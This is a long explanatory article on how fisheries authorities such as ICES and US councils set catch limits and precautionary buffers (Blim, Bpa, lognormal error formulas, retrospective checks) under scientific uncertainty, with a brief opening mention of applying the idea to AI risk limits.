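# Precautionary buffers and scientific-uncertainty control rules in fisheries management, and their use for AI risk limits

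## How a catch limit is calculated and where it goes wrong

Fisheries managers regulate fishing so that fish populations can keep replacing the fish that people catch. In much of Europe and North America, they do this mainly by setting a yearly catch limit for each stock, a population of one species that they treat as a unit. Scientists cannot count the fish in a stock, so they estimate the number, often with large errors. Since the 1990s, many authorities have therefore kept a buffer, a gap between a limit and the value at which they act or set the catch. The two best-documented systems belong to the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on fishing in the North Atlantic, and to the regional councils that manage fishing in US federal waters. People who set limits on AI risk must also act on inexact measurements of what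 they want to limit.

### From data to catch

In an invented example, scientists must recommend in 2026 how much cod can be caught from a stock in 2027. Their data run to the end of 2025. They have the tonnes landed at ports each year, measurements and ages for some of the fish, and an index from a research ship that has towed the same net over the same grounds every year. The index should rise and fall with the stock.

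The scientists feed all this into a stock assessment, a statistical model that follows each year class (the fish born in one year) as fishing and natural deaths thin it out. They look for the stock history that best fits the catches, the ages and the survey together. The two most important results are spawning-stock biomass (SSB), the total weight of mature fish, and fishing mortality (F), the rate at which fishing removes fish. F is an instantaneous rate, so if nothing else killed fish, an F of 0.3 would mean that boats take 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, of the stock in a year, rather than 30%.

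Suppose scientists estimate that SSB will be 80,000 tonnes at the start of 2027. This is a forecast, because the data stop a year earlier and the scientists have had to assume both the 2026 catch and the number of young fish now growing up. Such a lag is normal. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) gives a worked example in which an assessment made in 2020, with data through 2019, forecasts stock size at the start of 2021.

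The scientists now need values to compare the 80,000 tonnes with. One is the limit reference point, Blim, the stock size below which reproduction is impaired. When mature fish are plentiful, losing some of them hardly changes the number of young that survive (the recruitment), because the young compete for food and space, but when mature fish are scarce, fewer parents mean fewer young. Rosenberg and Restrepo (1993), in *The Eloquent Shrug*, a paper on how to express uncertainty in assessments, used a standard curve for this: R = aS/(1 + S/K), where R is recruitment, S is spawning biomass, and a and K are constants that scientists fit to each stock. Recruitment climbs towards a maximum of aK as S grows. At S = K it is half the maximum, and at half of K it is a third. Because recruitment changes gradually along the curve, with no sudden drop to mark the limit, someone has to choose where to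 put it. Rosenberg and Restrepo set Blim at K and conceded that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

Some stocks may have a size below which a decline causes further decline. This can happen through the Allee effect, in which each parent leaves fewer surviving young when numbers are low, for instance because fish fail to find mates. Participants in an ICES workshop on reference points raised the concern that this effect may matter more than scientists had thought (ICES, 2022).

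The other value is a target. Each year a stock produces some surplus, meaning growth and young fish beyond what it needs to stay the same size. A very small stock produces little surplus because it has few fish, and an unfished stock produces none on average because deaths cancel births and growth. The surplus peaks at a stock size between these two. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest long-term average catch the stock can give, and the fishing mortality that produces it is FMSY. For the invented cod, FMSY is 0.3 and Blim is 70,000 tonnes.

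Managers treat a target differently from a limit. A stock fished at exactly the target rate, FMSY, will fluctuate around its average size and spend roughly half its time below that average, even when nothing is wrong. Managers want the stock never to fall below the limit size, Blim, but they cannot guarantee this, so ICES aims for a probability of at least 95% that the stock is above it. Both values can change, because shifts in predators, prey and climate alter how much a stock can produce, and ICES regards its MSY reference points as valid for roughly five to ten years.

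A harvest control rule, a formula agreed in advance, turns the comparison into a catch. Under the ICES rule, F equals FMSY as long as SSB is at or above a value named MSY Btrigger. Below that value F falls in proportion:

F = FMSY × SSB / MSY Btrigger

In principle, MSY Btrigger is the low end of the range in which a stock's size fluctuates when boats fish it at FMSY. In practice, Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues (2022) noted in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)* that for a large majority of stocks ICES sets it equal to Bpa, a precautionary value somewhat above Blim that allows for error in the estimate of SSB. If MSY Btrigger is 100,000 tonnes for the cod, F becomes 0.3 × 80,000/100,000 = 0.24. If we ignore natural deaths and assume that boats catch only mature fish, that is 21% of the stock, or about 17,000 tonnes. Fishing at the full FMSY would have given nearly 21,000. If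 SSB were below Blim and the proportional cut were not enough to bring it back above Blim by the end of the year, ICES would advise a catch low enough to do so, or zero if no catch would.

The US method is partly similar. Scientists estimate current biomass, project it forward and apply FMSY to get an overfishing limit. The councils must then set the catch below that limit to allow for scientific uncertainty.

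Now suppose the cod's true SSB was 60,000 tonnes. The stock was already below its limit, and a catch of 17,000 tonnes removes 28% of it, which is an F of 0.33 and above FMSY. This can happen even when everyone follows the rule, and the scientists may discover the error a few years later or not at all.

### Five sources of error

In a paper for an ICES meeting, Rosenberg and Restrepo distinguished at least five kinds of error. One is process error, the natural variation of the stock. Pacific hake, a fish of the US and Canadian west coast, breeds very unevenly from year to year. In *Status of the Pacific Hake (whiting) stock in U.S. and Canadian waters*, Johnson, Edwards and colleagues (2025) estimated that the 1999 year class (the fish born that year) was very large and that those of 2000 to 2007 were relatively small, so for several years boats caught mostly fish born in 1999. Nobody could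 have predicted this from measurements made in 1998.

Measurement error is error in the observed quantities. A survey ship may miss the dense part of a shoal, or crews may throw fish overboard without recording them.

Model error means that the structure of the assessment is wrong. For example, if a net catches few old shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, either few old fish exist or the old ones avoid the net, and the two assumptions lead to very different estimates of the stock. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011) reported in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* that new evidence that old fish avoid the net was largely responsible for a big change in the thornyhead biomass estimates in 2005.

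Estimation error is inaccuracy in the numbers managers use, such as SSB and F. Any of the other errors can cause it, and it remains even when the model is right, because a short run of data may fit a large, lightly fished stock about as well as a small, heavily fished one.

Implementation error arises after the advice, when the actual catch differs from the planned one. Boats that catch several species in one net may exceed the limit for one species while still fishing for another. Fleets can also catch less than planned. In 2024 the whiting fleets caught 170,850 tonnes out of an allowed 555,000.

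All of these can be random or biased, and the difference matters a great deal for a buffer. Random errors fall on both sides of the truth and shrink when scientists average over more data. The average of four independent surveys has half the random error of one survey. A bias pushes every estimate the same way. For example, scientists survey whiting with sound, and to convert echoes into tonnes they need to know how strong an echo a fish of a given size returns. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Stock assessment of Pacific hake (whiting) in U.S. and Canadian waters* (2005), the figure in use rested on few observations at sea. If whiting return a weaker echo than scientists assume, every survey underestimates the biomass, and averaging more surveys that use the same figure does not correct the error.

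The newest year in an assessment is usually the least certain, but it also determines the catch. Fishing and surveys sample a year class many times as it ages, and each sample adds evidence of how many fish it began with. The youngest fish have been sampled once or not at all. In the 2025 whiting assessment, Johnson and colleagues had no survey data on the size of the 2022 to 2024 year classes, and they assumed average recruitment for fish born from 2023 onwards.

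Scientists revise their estimates for past years as data accumulate. The retrospective error is the difference between the original estimate for a year and later estimates for the same year. This error can make a growing stock look like a declining one. In February 2002, a panel of US and Canadian reviewers found that the whiting stock had declined for four years to its lowest point in 2001, according to PSARC (2002), the Canadian review committee that took part. Johnson and colleagues now place the low in 1999 and a brief peak in 2002, when the large 1999 year class was maturing. The reviewers had seen those fish only as juveniles.

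Later assessments are also estimates, so comparing earlier ones with them can miss an error that they all share. Simulation avoids this problem because the stock's true size is known. Rosenberg and Restrepo simulated cod-like populations for 15 years each. In each simulated year, they added errors to the catch and survey data, assessed the "perceived" stock, set a catch from it and took that catch from the "true" stock. (Fisheries scientists now call this kind of test a management strategy evaluation.) In overfished stocks, perceived recruitment was sometimes 60% higher than true recruitment. Rosenberg and Restrepo also compared a cautious reading of each biomass estimate with an optimistic one. For stocks that had been lightly fished, extra caution did not improve yield, but it reduced the risk of falling below the threshold and led to fewer mistaken judgements about which side of it the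 stock was on.

### The size of the error

Errors in stock estimates are mostly proportional, so an estimate of twice the true size is about as wrong as an estimate of half. Logarithms put these two errors at equal distances from zero, since ln 2 is 0.69 and ln 0.5 is −0.69. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, the errors themselves follow a lognormal distribution, and sigma (σ) is the standard deviation of the logarithms.

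Suppose the estimate is 100,000 tonnes, sigma is 0.36, and the true stock is equally likely to be above or below the estimate. One sigma corresponds to a factor of e^0.36, or 1.43, so the true stock has about a two in three chance of being between 70,000 tonnes (dividing by 1.43) and 143,000 tonnes (multiplying by 1.43). The 95% range is about 49,000 to 203,000 tonnes, roughly half to double the estimate. In tonnes, the range extends further above the estimate than below it, as it does in real assessments. For Pacific halibut at the start of 2026, IPHC (2025), the commission that manages the species for the US and Canada, estimated a spawning biomass of 75,300 tonnes, with a 95% interval of about 51,300 to 123,600.

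Fisheries rules often refer to a 5% tail, the end of a distribution that holds 5% of the probability. In a normal distribution the lower tail begins 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, which in the example is 100,000 × e^(−1.645 × 0.36), or about 55,000 tonnes. The true stock has a 5% chance of being smaller than that. If the years were independent, a stock with a 5% chance of being below its limit in any year would have a 64% chance of being below it at least once in twenty years. The real figure is lower, because most of the fish alive this year were alive last year and bad years come in runs.

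A tail probability is only as accurate as the sigma used to calculate it. Ralston and colleagues measured uncertainty in two ways for 17 well-studied stocks on the US west coast. The first was the error that each assessment reported for its own latest biomass estimate, which averaged 18%. The second was how far biomass estimates for the same stock and year, taken from successive assessments, lay from their mean. Pooled over all stocks, this gave a sigma of 0.36, which the formula CV = √(e^(σ²) − 1) converts to a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) of 37%. Assessments of the same stock therefore disagreed about twice as much as their reported errors suggested.

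Suppose scientists used a sigma of 0.18 in the example above when the right value was 0.36. They would calculate a 5% chance that the stock was smaller than 74,000 tonnes, but the actual chance would be about 21%.

The stated errors are too small because scientists calculate them as if the model were correct and quantities fixed beforehand, such as the natural death rate, were known exactly. Ralston and colleagues point out that scientists fix more quantities where data are poor, so the stated error is often, paradoxically, smaller than for stocks they know better. Shortspine thornyhead had a stated error of 9%, as low as any of the 17 stocks, but the highest sigma between assessments, 0.92. Ralston and colleagues consider even 0.36 a lower bound. It leaves out errors in the forecast and in FMSY, and repeated assessments reuse much of the same data, so a bias common to all of them does not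 show up as disagreement.

Whiting is one of the best-studied stocks on that coast, and scientists assessed it 15 times between 1991 and 2009. Their estimates of its spawning biomass in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. A catch of 250,000 tonnes would have been 21% of the smaller stock and 4% of the larger. Missing recent data cannot explain the spread, since scientists made every assessment at least six years after 1985. Ralston and colleagues list other reasons why assessments differ: model structure, the values that scientists fixed in advance, the data available, the software, and the people who did and reviewed the work. However, 1985 is an extreme case. Over the most recent twenty years of the series, whiting had a sigma of 0.29, less than the pooled figure.

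More data and better models have not solved the problem. Johnson and colleagues estimated the female spawning biomass of whiting at the start of 2025 at 1.22 million tonnes, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 3.03 million, which corresponds to a sigma of about 0.45. From this estimate, the default control rule gave a median catch limit of 561,000 tonnes for 2025, with an interval from 203,000 to 1.6 million. For 2026, the US–Canadian committee that recommends the limit took a more conservative approach instead of using the default rule and agreed on 380,000 tonnes, according to the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal.

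## 1995 to 2003: separating the limit from the precautionary point

With errors this large, a manager who waits until the estimate reaches the limit will often act too late. If an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, a stock that scientists estimate to be exactly at Blim has an even chance of being below it already. In 1995 governments agreed to make that chance very low, and over the next eight years ICES worked on how far from the limit managers would have to act.

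### Northern cod and the agreements of 1995

In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, once one of the largest cod stocks in the world. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. Canada had regularly assessed the stock and set quotas meant to let boats take about a fifth of the fishable cod each year. But in the 1980s scientists overestimated the stock, so the quotas let boats take a much larger share. ICES's *Study Group on the Further Development of the Precautionary Approach* (2003) still counted northern cod among the stocks that had fallen to a very low level and stayed there.

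Other North Atlantic stocks had collapsed before northern cod. Norwegian spring-spawning herring had more than 10 million tonnes of spawners in the 1950s, but the catch fell from a record 2 million tonnes in 1966 to zero five or six years later (Røttingen 2000, *A review of the process leading to the establishment of limit and precautionary reference points*). An important cause was that countries had no agreement on catch limits. Northern cod collapsed even though it had catch limits. Those limits depended on an estimate, and the rules made no allowance for the estimate being badly wrong.

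In June 1995 the Swedish government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) brought 34 experts to Lysekil to write guidelines, which appeared as FAO's *Precautionary approach to fisheries* (1995). The experts started from Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. Until then, the burden of proof had usually been on scientists to show that fishing was harming a stock before managers restricted it. The experts wanted boats to need permission in advance, with a standard of evidence that rose with the damage that fishing might do. In another paper, FAO advised that rules should "err on the safe side" in case of doubt, considering social and economic consequences as well as the fish.

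States adopted the UN Fish Stocks Agreement in the same year, and it took effect in 2001. Unlike FAO's voluntary guidelines, it is a treaty. It covers stocks that migrate long distances or straddle the border between national waters and the high seas. Its Annex II deals with reference points. IISD, a research institute that reported on the negotiations, traced the annex to a working group the conference formed in spring 1994 and to technical papers from FAO.

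Under Annex II, managers use two kinds of reference point. A limit marks the edge of the range in which a stock can still produce its maximum sustainable yield, and the risk of crossing it must be very low. A target expresses what managers want from the fishery, and they may overshoot it in some years but not on average. Managers must also agree in advance what they will do when a stock reaches a reference point. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) manages fishing in international waters off eastern Canada. According to its *Report of Scientific Council on the Development of Precautionary Approach* (1998), the agreement calls for reference points for both fishing mortality and spawning biomass, with FMSY as the minimum standard for the limit on fishing mortality, meaning that the limit may be lower than FMSY but not higher. Where information is poor, states must be more cautious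 and may borrow provisional values from similar stocks.

The annex gives no number for "very low" and no method for converting uncertainty into a distance from the limit. FAO had noted in a paper on reference points that scientists know the values of all such points only approximately, often with a poorly defined error. This made the method harder to supply than the number.

### Cautious percentiles for marine mammals

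Rules that reduce an estimate to allow for its error already existed for marine mammals. In 1994 the US Congress amended the Marine Mammal Protection Act so that the government must calculate a potential biological removal (PBR) for each stock. This is the number of animals that people can kill in a year, mostly by accident in fishing gear, without preventing the stock from reaching or keeping a productive size:

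PBR = Nmin × ½Rmax × Fr

Nmin is a cautious estimate of the number of animals, Rmax is the stock's maximum yearly growth rate, and Fr is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1 that is lowest for endangered stocks. Government scientists set Nmin at the 20th percentile of the abundance estimate, which the true population has an 80% chance of exceeding. Suppose a survey puts a porpoise stock at 10,000 animals with a coefficient of variation of 30%. The 20th percentile is then about 7,800, and with an Rmax of 4% and an Fr of 0.5, PBR is 7,800 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 78 porpoises. If the coefficient of variation were 80%, PBR would be 55. Fishermen who want a higher limit therefore have a reason to support better surveys.

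Scientists chose the 20th percentile for the population estimate by simulating the whole rule, in which the estimate is one input. The estimate has a 20% chance of being too high, but at least 95% of badly depleted populations in the simulations still recovered to their most productive size within 100 years, which was the result the scientists cared about.

The International Whaling Commission accepted a comparable rule, its catch limit algorithm, in 1994. The algorithm uses whale counts and past catch records to produce a probability distribution for the permissible catch, and sets the catch limit somewhat below the median. If the stock appears to be below 54% of its original size, the limit is zero. The commission has never used the algorithm to set commercial catches because its moratorium on commercial whaling remains in force. ICCAT (2000), the commission that manages Atlantic tuna,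 still named the whaling commission as one of at least three international bodies that had adopted precautionary procedures before the term "precautionary" became fashionable.

### From one threshold to four reference points

From 1991, ICES compared a number of stocks with a single threshold, the minimum biologically acceptable level (MBAL). This was usually the spawning biomass below which poor recruitment became more likely, but for some stocks it was the biomass at which scientists became concerned. Managers thus had the same number for the level they had to avoid and the level at which they had to act.

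An ICES study group met in Copenhagen in February 1997 and February 1998 to put the 1995 agreement into practice. It separated the limit from the precautionary point and defined each for biomass and for fishing mortality. Blim is the spawning biomass below which fewer young survive or nobody knows what happens to the stock. Flim is the fishing mortality that would eventually bring the stock down to Blim. Bpa is higher than Blim, and Fpa is lower than Flim ("pa" stands for precautionary approach). If scientists estimated that a stock was at or below Bpa, or that its fishing mortality was at or above Fpa, ICES would advise less fishing. ICES needed the limits mainly to calculate Bpa and Fpa. NAFO's scientists, summarizing the group's draft guidelines, expected the limits to play little part in the advice.

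ICES insisted that Bpa and Fpa were boundaries, not targets. It also wanted Fpa to be low enough that a stock fished at that rate would settle well above Bpa. Otherwise the stock would hover around Bpa, and the advice would change with every new estimate. For example, NAFO scientists simulated American plaice on the Grand Bank off Newfoundland with a limit of 150,000 tonnes and a buffer value of 220,000 tonnes. Under their rules for reopening the closed fishery, the simulated stock spent 85% of the time between the two.

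ICES also divided the work between scientists and managers. According to ICES's *Working Group on Precautionary Approach Terminology* (2001), the scientists saw identifying the limits as their responsibility but only suggested precautionary points, because the distance between the two depends partly on how much risk managers will accept.

ICES departed from Annex II in one respect, its choice of Flim. NAFO's scientists took FMSY as the highest permissible Flim, as the annex recommends. The ICES group preferred a cautious estimate of Fcrash, the fishing mortality at which a stock would eventually die out, or a related value. It argued, correctly, that FMSY depends heavily on the shape of the curve linking spawners to recruitment, which scientists usually know poorly, but it conceded that Fcrash has the same weakness. ICCAT observed that the choice looked rather risky but that a large buffer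 might bring Fpa down close to FMSY anyway. By its account, FMSY can be up to 43% of Fcrash for some kinds of fish. With the ICES group's recommended buffers from 1998, Fpa was 61–72% of Flim, so if Flim equaled Fcrash, fishing at Fpa still exceeded FMSY.

### Deriving the buffer

The formula for Bpa assumes that errors are lognormal, as in the examples above. If B is the true spawning biomass, then

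ln(estimate) = ln(B) + ε

where ε is an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Now take a stock that is exactly at its limit, so that B = Blim. Managers will mistake it for a safe stock if the estimate comes out at Bpa or higher, which happens when

ε ≥ ln(Bpa) − ln(Blim)

The upper 5% tail begins 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so to hold the chance of this mistake to 5%, the right-hand side must equal 1.645σ:

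ln(Bpa/Blim) = 1.645σ

Bpa = Blim × e^(1.645σ)

For fishing mortality the dangerous error is an underestimate, so the sign changes:

Fpa = Flim × e^(−1.645σ)

Here σ is the error in the estimate of F, which may differ from the error in biomass. If Flim is 0.6 and σ is 0.3, Fpa is 0.37.

According to ICCAT, the study group's first version, in 1997, used 2σ instead of 1.645σ. The change to 1.645σ in 1998 roughly doubled the accepted chance of error, from 2.3% to 5%. With a σ of 0.3, it raised Fpa from 55% to 61% of Flim.

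For example, ICES applies the formula to blue whiting, a small relative of cod in the Northeast Atlantic. *Blue whiting (Micromesistius poutassou) in subareas 1–9, 12, and 14* (2021), ICES's yearly advice for the stock, gives a Blim of 1.5 million tonnes and a σ of 0.246. Since 1.645 × 0.246 = 0.405 and e^0.405 is 1.5, Bpa is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 million tonnes. The three decimals of σ may come from rounding rather than careful measurement. In 1999 ICES had multiplied the stock's Blim by 1.51, which corresponds to a σ of 0.25. If someone rounded the product to 2.25 million tonnes and then solved the formula for σ, they would get 0.246.

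The 5% is the probability that a stock whose true size is Blim will be estimated at Bpa or above. It is easily misread as the probability that a stock estimated at Bpa is actually below Blim. Magnusson (2022), in *Bpa from Blim*, the documentation for software that calculates these points, describes the purpose of Bpa as checking whether we are at least 95% sure that the stock is above Blim, given the uncertainty of the estimate. The two probabilities are equal only if, before seeing the estimate, scientists have no reason to think one stock size more likely than another (on a logarithmic scale). Suppose instead that they know from experience that stocks under this kind of fishing tend to be near Blim, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on that scale, and that σ is also 0.3. An estimate of exactly Bpa then leaves a 12% chance that the stock is below Blim.

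Even without this complication, the 5% applies only to a stock whose estimate is exactly at Bpa. With a σ of 0.3, the chance of being below Blim is 50% if the estimate is at Blim and about 1% if it is at twice Blim. The figure also applies only to a single estimate in a single year. It does not cover poor recruitment in later years or an error in Blim, and ICES left out catches above the quota because it could not quantify them. The formula therefore does not imply that a stock would be below its limit in 5% of years.

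### How ICES chose the values

The formula needs a limit and a σ, and for many stocks scientists had firm evidence for neither. Hans Lassen and Henrik Sparholt of the ICES secretariat listed the technical basis of every reference point that ICES used in 1999, and ICES reprinted their list in the 2003 report. The list covers 63 stocks, about half of those ICES advised on.

| Basis of the value | Stocks with this basis for Blim | Stocks with this basis for Bpa |
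|---|---|---|
| Lowest observed spawning biomass | 36 | 13 |
| The other biomass reference point | 2 | 28 |
| Plot of recruitment against spawning biomass | 6 | 7 |
| The older threshold, MBAL | 5 | 6 |
| Other | 3 | 1 |
| Not defined | 11 | 8 |

The most common Blim was the lowest spawning biomass that scientists had estimated for any past year. Ideally, Blim would be the biomass at which recruitment begins to fall, but most data did not show such a point. When an ICES group inspected the plots for 66 stocks in 2002, it found a possible one in only 25. The justification for using the lowest observed biomass is that scientists have some idea of what happens to the stock at that size, but none of what happens below it.

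The lowest observed biomass could serve as either Blim or Bpa. Under the 1998 guidelines, as NAFO summarized them, scientists were to use it as Bpa if recruitment showed no sign of a decline at low stock sizes, and as Blim if there was any such sign or if the stock had varied over a very wide range. Using it as Bpa makes sense for a lightly fished stock, because its lowest observed biomass may still be large. But the choice depended on a judgement about a few scattered data points, and it affected how early managers would act. If the lowest observed biomass is 100,000 tonnes, they will act at 100,000 tonnes if they treat it as Bpa, but at 140,000 if they treat it as Blim and multiply by 1.4. ICES used it as Blim for stocks including Northeast Arctic cod and North Sea whiting, and as Bpa for stocks including mackerel and Irish Sea plaice.

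For σ, the 1998 guidelines suggested a typical range of 0.2 to 0.3. The list gives a numerical multiplier of Blim or of the lowest observed biomass for 29 stocks, and for 15 of them it is 1.4 or about 1.4. The σ behind a multiplier follows from the formula:

σ = ln(1.4)/1.645 = 0.20

Scientists had thus applied the lower end of the suggested range to stocks as different as North Sea sole, northern hake and sandeel. The multiplier was 1.63 for Kattegat cod, found between Denmark and Sweden, and 1.93 for Faroe Plateau cod, implying σ values of 0.30 and 0.40 respectively. The pooled σ of 0.36 that Ralston and colleagues later measured on the US west coast would give a multiplier of 1.81. Lassen and Sparholt could not tell how much of the variety in their list came from real differences between stocks and how much from inconsistent choices.

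Røttingen describes in detail how the values for Norwegian spring-spawning herring were set. The Blim of 2.5 million tonnes began as a rebuilding target that Norway adopted after the stock collapsed, based on a 1975 plot of recruitment against spawning biomass. ICES adopted it as the MBAL in the 1990s and as Blim in 1998. Later data supported it reasonably well. Recruitment was poor in 17 of the 18 years since 1970 in which the spawning stock had been below 2.5 million tonnes. In the 12 years above that level, the herring produced two strong year classes and three or four average ones.

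The evidence for the buffer was weaker. An ICES working group set σ at 0.4, which gives a Bpa of 4.8 million tonnes, and rounded the result to 5 million. Røttingen wrote that the 0.4 had no sound statistical basis and came from a "subjective feeling" for the uncertainty, after the group had seen how much its assessments disagreed. In 2000 a calculation from the survey data alone gave a σ of 0.17, which would have put Bpa at 3.3 million tonnes, and the group thought that 0.4 might be too high. Because stated errors tend to be considerably smaller than real ones, the subjective figure may well have been the better of the two.

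The managers of the herring stock also used the choice that ICES had left to them. ICES had proposed an Fpa of 0.15, originally with a catch ceiling of 1.5 million tonnes. The working group simulated both measures together in 1998 and 1999, and estimated the risk that the stock would fall to Blim within ten years at 21% and then 19%. In October 1999 the countries that fished the stock agreed on a maximum fishing mortality of 0.125 instead. Røttingen thought they may have found the risk too high. The stricter rate reduced the advised catch for 2001 from 894,000 to 753,000 tonnes. ICES welcomed the stricter rate but kept its own Fpa at 0.15, apparently without discussing whether a risk of 14–21% was low.

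For some stocks, scientists set Bpa at an older threshold instead of calculating it with the formula. For North Sea cod, Blim was 70,000 tonnes, the rounded lowest observed biomass, and Bpa was the old MBAL of 150,000 tonnes. When quotas for 1999 fell and the industry protested, Horwood (1999) explained the two values to fishermen as a red light and an amber light in *The Precautionary Approach*, a *Fishing News* article. The stock was then estimated at 136,000 tonnes, between the two values, so the light was amber. With a σ between 0.2 and 0.3, the formula would have put Bpa between 97,000 and 115,000 tonnes, below the estimated biomass, so no cut would have been needed. The older threshold was more cautious, but it had no stated probability.

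In other cases scientists calculated the limit from the precautionary point. For herring in the Gulf of Riga, Bpa was the MBAL, and Blim was 0.71 times Bpa, the inverse of the usual multiplier of 1.4. For North Sea haddock, Flim was 1.4 times Fpa, and for Faroe Plateau cod it was 1.93 times Fpa. A buffer set this way has the right width for the assumed σ, but no separate biological evidence shows that the stock is harmed at the limit.

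Reference points for fishing mortality were less well defined than those for biomass. Flim was undefined for 30 of the 63 stocks, and scientists derived Fpa from Flim for only 15. For 14 others they used Fmed, the rate at which recruitment had been enough to replace the spawners in about half of past years, and for 16 they used projections of the stock over the following years. Fpa therefore meant different things for different stocks. ICES counted four meanings, including a rate at which true fishing mortality might already be at Flim and a rate at which the stock might fall below Bpa within several years.

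### A buffer based on past errors

By 2002 some stocks had fallen below their previous lowest biomass without affecting recruitment, and changes to the assessment models had shifted the historical estimates that scientists had used to set Blim. A first check on past assessments had also suggested that the multipliers were too small. In December 2002 another ICES study group met in Copenhagen and proposed a different method for calculating the reference points. ICES published the method in the 2003 report.

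The group wanted to estimate Blim from the data wherever possible. One method, segmented regression, fits two straight lines to the plot of recruitment against spawning biomass, one rising from zero and the other flat. Blim is the biomass at which they meet. Earlier in 2002, scientists had suggested using the 10th percentile of the uncertainty about this meeting point as Blim and the 90th percentile as Bpa. The group rejected this because those percentiles reflect uncertainty about the limit, whereas the buffer should allow for uncertainty about the stock.

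To find Bpa, the group proposed to use the retrospective errors of each stock. Scientists would choose a recent, reliable assessment and treat its figures for earlier years as the true stock. For each of those years they would run the assessment again with only the data available at the time. This gives pairs of numbers, the estimate made then and the supposed truth. They would plot the first against the second and draw a line from the origin so that only an accepted share of the points, 10% or less, lay above it. The slope of the line, β, replaces e^(1.645σ):

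Bpa = β × Blim

Suppose scientists have an original estimate and a later one for each of ten years. In nine of those years the original estimate was no more than 1.5 times the later one, and in the other year it was 1.7 times as high. On a plot of original against later estimates, a line with a slope of 1.5 leaves one of the ten points above it, so Bpa is 1.5 times Blim.

Setting Fpa required an extra step. For each past year, scientists would calculate the catch they would have advised for each intended fishing mortality, then the fishing mortality that catch would have caused in the "true" stock. If the assessment had overestimated the stock, this realised fishing mortality would be higher than the intended one. Fpa would be the highest intended fishing mortality that still carried a low risk of the realised one exceeding Flim.

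The main advantage of the comparison with later figures is that it captures bias, whereas the formula assumes that errors are centred on the truth. If an assessment overestimates the stock by 20% every year with hardly any scatter, σ is close to zero and the formula gives almost no buffer, while the comparison gives a β of 1.2. The group thought scientists should not assume they had removed such biases until they could demonstrate it. The comparison also needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it gives a value specific to the stock rather than one taken from a typical range.

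The method also has drawbacks. With ten pairs, one or two unusual years determine the buffer, and setting a buffer for a 5% risk takes at least twenty pairs. For stocks with shorter records, the group could offer only an educated guess or a comparison with similar stocks, which is close to what ICES had done in 1998. The method also misses any error that all the assessments share, and it covers only past errors, made with the surveys and fisheries of the time.

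The group had no time to test its method for either precautionary point. According to Magnusson, the 2017 ICES technical guidelines still define Bpa as Blim × e^(1.645σ), where σ is the standard error of the latest biomass estimate.

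## 2002 to 2008: the first checks on the ICES buffers

ICES set most of its buffers in 1998 from a typical range of σ, without measuring the errors in its past estimates. Over the next ten years, researchers compared the buffers with actual errors, checked old advice against later assessments, and questioned what managers could learn from the precautionary points.

### Buffers compared with forecast errors

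In 2002 Bertelsen and Sparholt compared the uncertainty built into the buffers for 33 stocks with the uncertainty of the catch forecasts, and found that the buffer was too small for most of the stocks.

Hauge (2003) explained in *The Fragility of Precautionary Reference Points* that managers compare Bpa with a forecast because they want enough spawners to remain after the next year's fishing. If scientists choose σ to cover only errors in the assessment, the buffer does not cover the errors that the forecast adds.

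The most common ratio of Bpa to Blim in ICES's list is 1.4, which gives a stock with a Blim of 100,000 tonnes a Bpa of 140,000. If σ is about 0.2, a stock at its limit has a 5% chance of being assessed as safe. If the forecast's σ is actually 0.4, the chance is 20%, and Bpa would have to rise to 193,000 tonnes to keep the chance at 5%. Managers would then have to start cutting catches while the stock was still nearly twice its limit. A buffer that is too small does no harm to a stock that stays far above Bpa, but few North Sea stocks did.

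### North Sea advice in hindsight

Piet and Rice (2004), in *Performance of precautionary reference points in providing management advice on North Sea fish stocks*, asked whether ICES's advice had pointed in the right direction. They studied 17 stocks, including cod, plaice, sole, herring and mackerel. They treated the 2002 assessment as the true state of each stock in earlier years and compared it with what ICES had advised at the time.

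They counted a hit if ICES advised a cut for a stock outside its precautionary points, or no cut for a stock inside them. They counted a miss if ICES advised the same or a larger catch for a stock outside the points, and a false alarm if it advised a cut for a stock inside them. They scored the advice three times, judging the stocks by fishing mortality, by biomass, and by both together. Each case in the table is one stock in one year, and some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

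| Criterion | Hit: stock outside, cut advised | Hit: stock inside, no cut advised | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing mortality (Fpa) | 45% | 6% | 46% | 4% |
| Biomass (Bpa) | 34% | 29% | 26% | 12% |
| Both | 35% | 27% | 24% | 14% |

With both criteria, 62% of the advice was right, 24% of cases were misses and 14% were false alarms. Piet and Rice preferred this combination because it had about as many hits as biomass alone and slightly fewer misses. They considered fishing mortality alone a dangerous basis for advice, at least with Fpa set as it was then.

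However, 62% is not much better than a simple rule would have done. With both criteria, 59% of cases were outside the reference points, so recommending a cut every year without looking at any data would have scored 59% hits, no misses and 41% false alarms. For herring and mackerel, the real advice was right in 82% of the cases in which the stock was inside its reference points, but in only 31% of those in which it was outside, when good advice mattered most. These two species provided only 30 cases in all.

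The study is also an imperfect test of the buffers. The record started around 1988, and ICES did not define Bpa and Fpa until 1998, so Piet and Rice judged much of the advice by standards that did not exist when ICES gave it. Hits started to become more common in the mid-1990s, before the new points could have caused the improvement. Piet and Rice also compared stocks with Bpa, not with Blim. A stock slightly below Bpa counted as a miss if ICES advised no cut, even if the stock was safely above Blim. Their miss rate therefore cannot be compared with the 5% in the Bpa formula.

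### Why so few stocks were in good condition

Although most of the advice was right, Piet and Rice found that probably fewer than 10% of North Sea stocks were within both precautionary points. Part of the discrepancy comes from the way they counted. The 10% figure covers only stocks on the safe side of both points, but when they scored the advice by both criteria, they must have counted a stock as outside only if it had crossed both. A stock with plenty of spawners thus counted as safe even if boats were fishing it too hard. No other reading fits the table, because fishing mortality was below Fpa in only 10% of cases, yet 41% of cases counted as inside.

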